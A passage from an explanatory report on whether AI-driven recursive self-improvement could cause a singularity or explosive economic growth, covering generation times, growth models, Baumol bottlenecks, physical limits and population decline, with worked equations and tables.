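The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous. But people or AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one full round the "generation time" and argues that most models neglect it.

The delay between rounds of feedback sometimes hardly matters. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. Rounds of AI development, by contrast, can take months or years.

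Under the hyperbolic rule dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year if growth is continuous. If the rule is applied once a year instead, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A fixed generation time rules out a mathematical singularity, however much each round adds, because A is finite after every round and only a finite number of rounds can occur before any given date.

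A mathematical singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if both the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

Suppose the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years and ten thousand take 9.8. The total grows without limit, so no gain per round, however large, produces a singularity on this schedule. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is almost the same, all the rounds together take about 101 years. A singularity then follows even if the gain in each round shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

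Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. The table compares it with a version in which no doubling can take less than a month, for instance because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Months taken, no minimum | Total months | Months taken, one-month minimum | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
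| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.375 | 47.6 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.19 | 47.8 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.0002 | 48.0 | 1 | 59.5 |

The two processes are identical for almost four years. At the date of the singularity, the process with a minimum doubling time has reached only 64 times its starting speed. From then on its speed doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth, though about 4,000-fold a year.

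### How short a generation can become

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The loops that could improve AI vary greatly in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, finding a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also produce improvements.

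Forethought is more optimistic about training time. If software becomes 30 times as efficient at training, a company can use a factor of ten to train a larger system and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner. A two-month training run would then take about three weeks. Companies would have strong reasons to make this trade during an explosion, because a system trained slowly could be out of date by the time it was finished. Other improvements, such as better instructions or brief additional training, don't require a new system. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

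Ord and Forethought disagree less than they seem to. Several rounds of shorter training are enough for a period of rapidly accelerating progress, which Ord also thinks possible. A mathematical singularity would require training rounds to keep getting shorter for ever, which Forethought doesn't expect either. The length of the shortest useful round remains uncertain, and it determines how fast progress could eventually become. In Solomonoff's example, a minimum of one year instead of one month would end the acceleration after the second doubling.

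Faster research could have dramatic effects even if its speed then stayed constant. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, in which Davidson summarises work with Tom Houlden, gives about a 20 per cent chance that software improvements alone would fit more than ten years of progress into one, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would fit in more than three. These are guesses informed by a model, but they imply that even people who take the explosion seriously see about a 40 per cent chance of three years' progress or less.

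### From acceleration to an S-curve

A minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability would end an explosion in two steps. In Ord's account, people do the research at first, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a machine pace, provided that each round still improves capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability nears its ceiling, growth slows and the curve turns out to be logistic.

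The fast exponential phase could be quite short. Suppose the computers in the example with a one-month minimum have a ceiling of a million times their starting speed. They reach the minimum after not quite four years, at 32 times their starting speed. If they approach the ceiling logistically, their growth rate has fallen by a tenth only about a year later, when they reach 100,000 times their starting speed.

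The order of the phases depends on which limit comes first. If the ceiling is low, growth could level off while rounds of improvement are still getting shorter, without going through a machine-paced exponential phase. If each round adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth becomes linear once rounds reach their minimum length.

The proposed limits would stop progress at very different levels of capability. Ord observes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. It might also need more resources than one solar system contains. Progress could level off long before that if silicon chips reached their best possible design, or if neural networks turned out to be far less efficient than some unknown alternative. Data could also run out in subjects where people have written little down, or where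 the important knowledge is hard to put into words. The first AI systems used to improve AI might also have shortcomings that stop them from ever building anything much better.

Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached perfect rationality. Two explosions could end at different levels if they began with different methods. Forethought's main argument for a high ceiling is that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, so there is no particular reason for the limit to be slightly above human level. This makes an immediate ceiling unlikely for intelligence in general, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of a particular kind of chip or neural network.

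Some parts of AI development have obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on chips. If it already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two. They expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose training involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops rising until the other step improves too.

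A measure of AI can go to infinity when the ability behind it only reaches its maximum. For example, the average number of tasks per failure is ten for a system that fails once in ten tasks, a thousand for one that fails once in a thousand, and infinite for one that never fails. This measure has a mathematical singularity, though the success rate has only risen from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a measure of roughly this type. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, and a system could achieve that without being creative or able to learn from few examples.

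### The strength of the loop in 2026

AI systems already write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports company figures showing that Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code in 2026, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its programming tool Claude Code. Each employee produced about eight times as much code as before.

Eight times as much code can yield much less than eight times as much research. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The rest, such as choosing questions and waiting for experiments, would then take almost nine-tenths of the time. Companies may also write more code because it has become easier to produce, with less benefit from each extra line.

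OpenAI's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs largely by themselves, has also risen steeply. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on them rose from close to zero in February to around $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much faster OpenAI's systems improve as a result.

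Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the full loop by multiplying the effects of better AI on research effort, of more effort on software, and of better software on capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and chips. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and find that the product reaches 1 when each additional point makes AI research 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared.

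If each point on the index raised research productivity by 15 per cent, five points would double it. A threshold of 15 per cent therefore implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the index by about five points, just enough to double effort again. At 9 per cent per point, five points raise productivity by only 54 per cent, and the next round is smaller. The feedback is then roughly 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself.

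A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI considerably. If the loop's strength stays at 0.6, each unit of progress from people and chips leads to another 0.6 units, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of 2.5. In the long run, progress would be 2.5 times as fast as without feedback. But it would still depend on growing outside inputs, and it would slow down if they stopped growing.

These numbers are rough. In METR's note, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Engineers may overstate how much AI helps them, and the calculation treats each point on the index as equally useful for research, even though the index's units are arbitrary. The researchers also find that the return has been increasing lately, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The loop is probably real and getting stronger, but still too weak to sustain itself.

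Faster progress alone would not prove that the threshold had been crossed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that improvements can arrive more quickly even while each takes more work, if more researchers work in parallel or share their results better. This was already true of technologies that had no part in their own design. The paper therefore uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a chain of systems in which each new system makes the next comparable improvement take less work, or gets a larger improvement from the same resources.

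### Why measurements along the way cannot settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues think the product of the three effects is arguably the most important thing to track when judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Ord thinks such measurements have limited value as evidence of an explosion because they describe only the part of the curve AI has already covered. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire curve, and returns could strengthen or weaken later.

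Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. It is growing faster than an exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would follow a curve close to e^(0.05t²) (with t in months), which stays finite at every date. Kendiukhov points out that any of his growth rules can match the current growth rate with a suitable constant in front, so we can't tell from that rate which rule will apply once AI replaces the engineers who build it.

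Near the threshold, a small error in the exponent can greatly change the long-run forecast. For example, three curves start at 1 with the same initial growth rate and follow dA/dt = A^0.95, dA/dt = A and dA/dt = A^1.05, with time in years. After two years they have reached 6.7, 7.4 and 8.2, and the uncertainty in most AI measures would hide these differences. After 20 years the first has reached about one million and the second 485 million, while the third has gone to infinity.

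This argument weakens forecasts of a fizzle as much as forecasts of an explosion. The estimate that the loop has 60 per cent of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration is evidence against such acceleration now, but doesn't rule it out after the next major improvement. A measured strength of 120 per cent wouldn't show how long the acceleration would last, either. The difference between very fast and infinite growth may not matter much to people who have to deal with the consequences. A tenfold speed-up would be visible in the measurements whether or not growth was heading towards infinity.

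Ord recommends tracking how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time falls. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training stage and the later stage in which systems practise on problems with checkable answers.

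## From better AI to faster growth of the whole economy

An explosion in AI capability would start a new growth phase only if the output of the whole economy also grew faster. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth over the next few years, while Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year under certain conditions. The investment manager ARK Invest considers 7 per cent plausible, a rate that would double the economy every decade.

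The usual threshold for explosive growth, used in Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, is 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. An economy growing this fast doubles every 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that gross world product has to exceed its highest previous level by 30 per cent, so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900, so 30 per cent would be the next tenfold rise. Growth of 30 per cent a year would still be far slower than the growth Hanson forecasts, in which the economy doubles in weeks.

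Most economists have not expected explosive growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert gave a 90 per cent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year, on average, until 2100. But the experts weren't asked about explosive growth or shown any figures from before 1900, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Economists now take the question more seriously. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed a statement in July 2026 calling for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI.

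### Workers that an economy can build

In standard growth models, investment alone cannot keep output growing. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less output than the last because the same workers have to operate more machines. Long-run growth therefore has to come from more people or better technology. If machines can do everything workers do, investment can add labor as well as equipment, so a fixed number of human workers no longer limits growth.

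Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the simplest case. Once machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then

growth rate of output = g + sA − d,

where g is the growth rate of technology. As A rises, so does the growth rate, though it stays finite at every date.

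This acceleration can be slow. Suppose each unit of machinery produces a third of a unit of output a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year and technology improves by 1 per cent a year. Growth starts at 4.3 per cent a year and takes about 140 years to reach 30 per cent. Growth can explode soon after automation only if AI workers cost little relative to what they produce, or if technology improves faster.

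Technology could improve faster if machines also did the research, since more output would then pay for more researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AKᵃ, where K now includes AI workers. Recall that r is the number of times technology doubles when the research behind it doubles. Their condition for accelerating growth is then

a + r > 1.

Doubling K multiplies output by 2ᵃ, and doubling research eventually multiplies it by a further 2ʳ. If a + r is above 1, doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

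Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the American economy as a whole, much lower than the estimates for software. If machines did all the work in production as well as research, a could be 1, and each doubling of inputs would raise output 2.5-fold. If machines did all the research while people still did the other work, a would stay at about 0.3, and a + r would be only 0.62. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, which reviews several kinds of model, similarly finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. An intelligence explosion confined to research could therefore leave the economy growing at a fairly ordinary rate.

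### How fast the economy could grow

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tried to keep his assumptions conservative. In his basic model, technology improves at a fixed rate and doubling every input less than doubles output, so there can be no mathematical singularity. His formula with the numbers put in is

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent and the price of computers halves every two years. While people do all the labour, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once computers can do it too, output grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, so that human labour has an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

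The jump comes almost entirely from falling computer prices. At first, cheaper computers affect only an input with an exponent of 0.02, but later they also make labour cheaper, which raises the exponent to 0.27. The formula would give growth of 21 per cent if prices halved every five years instead of every two, and 4.3 per cent, about the same as with human workers, if prices stopped falling. In this model, a stall in chip technology would therefore prevent explosive growth even if machines could do every job.

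Erdil and Besiroglu instead calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be if technology stopped improving altogether. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if building a worker costs at most

s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000, and investing 20 per cent of output would be enough. Western countries have invested that much in the past. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, so the difference between the two estimates amounts to about eight years of progress.

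The calculation leaves out two large costs. The first is replacing chips, which don't last long. If 30 per cent of them wear out each year, the economy has to invest about 40 per cent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. The second is robots, since many jobs require a body. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000. If every $15,000 AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest 83 per cent of its output under the same formula, even before counting wear. Mass production might make robots much cheaper, but the argument is stronger for office work than for building houses.

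### Adding up the feedback loops

In the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified version shows how the parts add up. Let f₁ be the share of labour tasks that AI does in producing goods and services, and f₂, f₃ and f₄ its shares in general research, software research and hardware research. With illustrative values for the returns, growth is explosive if

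f₁ + 0.5f₂ + f₃ + 5f₄ > 1.

The weight on software or hardware is that field's r. Hardware has the largest weight because chips have improved a lot relative to the research that went into them, and because better chips give every sector more AI labour. The weight on general research is the economy-wide r of 0.32 divided by labour's share of income (0.64), since better technology also leads to more capital.

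If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes 7.5f > 1, so a share just over 13 per cent is enough. Davidson and colleagues' calibration also gives 13 per cent. They find that 8 per cent would already double the long-run growth rate, because additional feedback has a larger effect as the total approaches the threshold.

In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in the other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. In the simplified condition, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.3. But Forethought's estimates of r for software with a fixed stock of chips start at 0.5, and with that value the total is only about 0.8. The forecast therefore depends on the same uncertain number as the argument for a software explosion. Davidson and colleagues also note that if the total is only just above the threshold, output could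 take many decades to diverge.

The 13 per cent figure is also based on the assumption that abundant AI labour in some tasks can make up for a shortage of people in the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect the tasks left to people to limit output more than this in practice. Each addition of AI labour would then raise output by less than the last, and growth would gradually slow. They also show that growth could still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

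### The tasks that remain

Aghion and colleagues base their main objection on an observation by the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a larger share of their income on the products of industries that have not improved. This is why farming and manufacturing have shrunk as shares of many economies. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth depends on tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however good the economy gets at everything else.

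Even so, automating most tasks could raise output enormously. Suppose AI makes some tasks practically free and their workers move to the remaining share f. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Here ρ is negative, and the more negative it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage in one task with more of another. In the last column of the table, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions.

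| Tasks left to people | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −2 | Output with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |

Automating 13 per cent of tasks, which was enough for explosive growth in the 2026 model, raises output by at most about a third here. Automating 90 per cent raises it at least tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values of ρ between −1.2 and −0.14 plausible, based on how well capital has replaced labour in the United States. If they are right, the second column of the table is fairly cautious. But their evidence comes from an economy where people still do most of the work.

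These gains happen only once, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10 per cent if it takes fifty. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force of 165 million.

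Gradual automation might not speed up growth. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Nearly every task is eventually automated, yet growth settles at a steady rate and people still earn about two-thirds of all income from the few tasks they have left. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the automation of the past two centuries may have worked like this, which would explain why growth stayed so steady despite so much automation.

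### Slow experiments

Some essential steps may stay slow even when machines do all the work. Computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, but Aghion and colleagues note that economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved much less in that time, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more efficient they can become. Research may face a similar limit. If useful ideas are running out, AI can get better at finding them but cannot increase the number left to find.

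Hanson pointed out in 1998 that a technology has to improve nearly every kind of investment to speed up the whole economy. Even free electricity generation would have little effect at first, because customers pay mostly for transmission. He also warned against assuming that the economy must speed up to match its computers, since slower physical processes could limit its growth.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. A richer economy could run many more experiments at once, and better theory could make some unnecessary, but neither would make a crop ripen sooner. Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore expects the effect of AI to vary between fields, depending on how many research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Software development has few such slow steps, so it is a poor guide to how much AI would speed up medicine or construction.

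### Regulation

Governments could limit the computing power companies use to train AI, ban AI from working unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to withhold training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that such measures would prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for avoiding them would be enormous. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it.

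Limits on computing power would also become less effective over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued, training a system of a given ability would take 180 to 10,000 times less computing power after a decade. Enforcing a rule that at first affected only a few data centres might eventually require surveillance of ordinary companies.

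Their historical example is England, which prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, which is different from safety rules that would slow adoption everywhere. Such rules also wouldn't need to stop automation to prevent explosive growth. In the example of a hundredfold gain, spreading automation over fifty years instead of ten would be enough.

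### Whether everything depends on exact values

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the models themselves, calling their forecasts a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. In the simplest model, growth from investment eventually fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1. Nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to tell which case applies, especially for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

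Erdil and Besiroglu had already answered this. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates for any exponent above 0.68, which leaves a comfortable margin. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that r won't stay at 0.32 when there are vastly more AI researchers, and expects it to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. The margin would then disappear, and acceleration would again depend on the exponent's precise value. The foundation also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza ever more efficiently, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those.

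Hanson's work supports both sides of this dispute. In a version of his model where technology improves with experience, reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any date from a model of this type. But in his basic version, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year with diminishing returns throughout and no such sensitivity. Whether growth accelerates for ever depends on the exact exponents, but growth could pass 30 per cent a year for a decade or two without accelerating for ever.

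The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that people would buy so much more output, because they have limited time to use it. Jay Leno owns a large collection of cars, for example, but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude, without any new technology. Demand therefore seems unlikely to be the first limit on growth, though it might become one later.

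Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century, but they caution against putting much confidence in that estimate. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to spread through the economy in a series of S-curves that together produce a faster but temporary burst of growth. It accepts that this burst could be dramatic but finds sustained growth of 30 per cent hard to imagine.

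### When faster growth would become visible

Whichever view is right, official growth figures would give little early warning. Suppose total output starts at 100 and an automated sector makes up 1 per cent of it. That sector doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Automated sector | Rest of the economy | Sector's share | Total growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
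| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 111 | 13% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% | 15% |
| 6 | 64 | 118 | 35% | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% | 37% |
| 8 | 256 | 125 | 67% | 53% |

In the first two years, an ordinary boom could explain the higher growth. By the third year, growth is above its rate in the mid-1960s, and by the seventh it has passed 30 per cent. Explosive growth therefore arrives about four years after the first clear sign in total output. Anyone watching the sector would have had much more warning, because at the same pace it took almost seven years to grow from 0.01 per cent of output to 1 per cent.

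The table assumes that the sector's prices keep pace with those in the rest of the economy. If its real output doubles every year but its relative prices halve each year, its share of spending stays at 1 per cent and total growth stays at about 4 per cent, however long the doublings continue. If its prices fall faster, both its share of spending and its contribution to growth shrink. This is Baumol's effect, and computers have so far followed this pattern more closely than the one in the table. Rapid growth in the quantity of AI labour is therefore weak evidence of a new growth phase unless AI's share of spending also rises.

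### Physical limits

Even if AI removed every human bottleneck, growth would eventually have to stop. Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He concludes that the growth people now consider normal cannot last very long compared with human history, and that it could end in stagnation, collapse or a short explosion of growth.

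A faster-growing economy would reach the same limit much sooner, in about 620 years if it grew at 30 per cent a year and in 234 years if it doubled every year. Karnofsky allows that future technology might somehow get that much value out of an atom, but he doubts it will.

Growth would meet more ordinary limits first. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris, who notes that even the historical average growth rate of 3.5 per cent would make the economy about 30 times as large in a century. Morris thinks the world doesn't have enough of the resources it currently uses to support that, so production would have to change profoundly. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that physical limits exist, but find that people who cite such limits rarely show that they would keep growth below any particular rate. A ceiling on output mainly limits how long fast growth can last.

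Limits on energy could end the fast growth within decades. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy and sunlight were the only source, the economy could grow at most 8,700-fold without expanding into space. If it followed a logistic curve that starts at 30 per cent growth a year, it would reach a tenth of that limit after 26 years, half after 35 and nine-tenths after 43. Producing ten times as much from each unit of energy would delay the halfway point by only about nine years.

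## A plateau of centuries caused by a falling population

Technology could stop advancing long before it reaches any natural limit. New ideas come from people, and most people now live in countries with too few births to keep the population constant. If the world's population shrinks before machines can take over research, technology could stand still for centuries. This is the strongest argument for a long plateau, because it doesn't depend on where the limit of technology lies.

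### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Its best-known example is the regular doubling in the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The paper also found rising effort and falling productivity in other industries, products and firms.

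Progress can still continue. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept hiring researchers. But the number of researchers can grow only if the population grows or a larger share of people do research. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so in the long run the number of researchers has to rise or fall with the population.

### Living standards when population shrinks

Economists usually assume that population is constant or growing. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if it shrinks. He uses the research equation given earlier for AI, with people as the researchers:

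(dA/dt)/A = αN^λA^(−β), where N = N₀e^(−ηt).

A is technology, N is population and η is the rate at which population falls. The constant α sets the productivity of research, and λ and β again stand for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. If technology grows at rate g when the decline begins, the solution is

A(t) = A₀[1 + (βg/λη)(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β).

Over time, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and A approaches a fixed limit. Income per person rises with A, so it levels off too.

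The reason is easiest to see when λ is 1. If population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future generations together will do only as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. A finite amount of research produces a finite number of ideas, even if ideas never get harder to find.

The table shows where income per person would level off, compared with its level when the population starts to fall, if technology was then growing by 1 per cent a year. The two right-hand columns use values from Bloom and colleagues' case studies.

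| Population decline per year | Ideas get no harder to find (β = 0, λ = 1) | β = 2, λ = 0.75 | β = 3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

If the population declines by 1 per cent a year, half of the rise is over within about 50 to 75 years under either of the more realistic pairs of values. Jones calls the outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Bricker and Ibbitson, because living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. Technology and income per person reach a plateau, but total output falls along with the population.

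A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. If population stayed constant, with β at 3 and λ at 1, income would pass the shrinking population's limit of 1.6 times its starting level after a century and reach about 3.1 times that level after a thousand years. Growth would become extremely slow, but income would have no upper limit.

A shrinking population could get richer if each person inherited more machines and buildings, but Jones points out that capital per person keeps rising only if population falls faster than capital wears out. Capital wears out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations have shrunk by perhaps 1 per cent or less.

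In GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Charles Jones said his result was a study of one force and "not a prediction." The limit appears for any reasonable values of β and λ, but its practical importance depends on how soon and how fast population falls, and on whether research still requires people.

### When population might peak

The UN (2024) expects world population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the peak in 2084, and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the projection of 10.3 billion still stood in July 2026. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* explains that population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall because the large generations born earlier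 are now having children.

*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a lower projection by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, then fall "first slowly, then fast". Replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant, is usually given as 2.1. They put the world figure nearer 2.2 because more children die young in poor countries, and they think actual fertility has probably just fallen below that level. The UN doesn't expect this to happen for another two decades or so.

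Their evidence includes a statistical model of fertility in 236 countries since 1950. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility has a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them, and none of these trends is levelling off. The decline is now concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, which the UN had counted on to keep the average up. Aris adds that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected.

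The shortfall in births is a good reason to expect an earlier peak than the UN does, especially since the UN has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off too soon. Even so, population will peak in 2056 only if the downward trends continue for decades, and past fertility rates can't show that they will. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

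How fast the population falls after its peak matters as much as when it peaks. The UN projects that population in 2100 will be only about 1 per cent below its peak and still 24 per cent above its 2024 level. A shrinking population could hardly have stopped innovation by then, although slower population growth would already have held it back.

### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson expects the population decline to cause a pause in innovation. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink at about the same rate as the population. To estimate how much innovation is left, he imagines an economy that grows exponentially until some date and then shrinks exponentially forever.

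Suppose output is Y when the decline begins and halves every H years. The total output from then on is

∫ Y·2^(−t/H) dt = YH/ln 2,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. It is finite, just like the total amount of research in Jones's model. If the economy had instead kept growing with a doubling time of D years, its total output over the next T years would have been

∫ Y·2^(t/D) dt = (YD/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1),

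with the integral running from zero to T. Setting the two totals equal gives H = D(2^(T/D) − 1), and solving for T gives Hanson's formula:

T = D log₂(1 + H/D).

If innovation is proportional to output, the shrinking economy will produce as much innovation over its whole future as T more years of normal growth would. When D and H are equal, T equals D.

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980, and assumes the decline begins in 30 years. In the last column of the table, the decline begins in 58 years, at the UN's projected population peak in 2084.

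| Halving time | Births per woman | Years' worth after decline begins | Total, decline in 30 years | Total, decline in 58 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 | 58 | 86 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 | 73 | 101 |
| 120 years | 1.77 | 62 | 92 | 120 |

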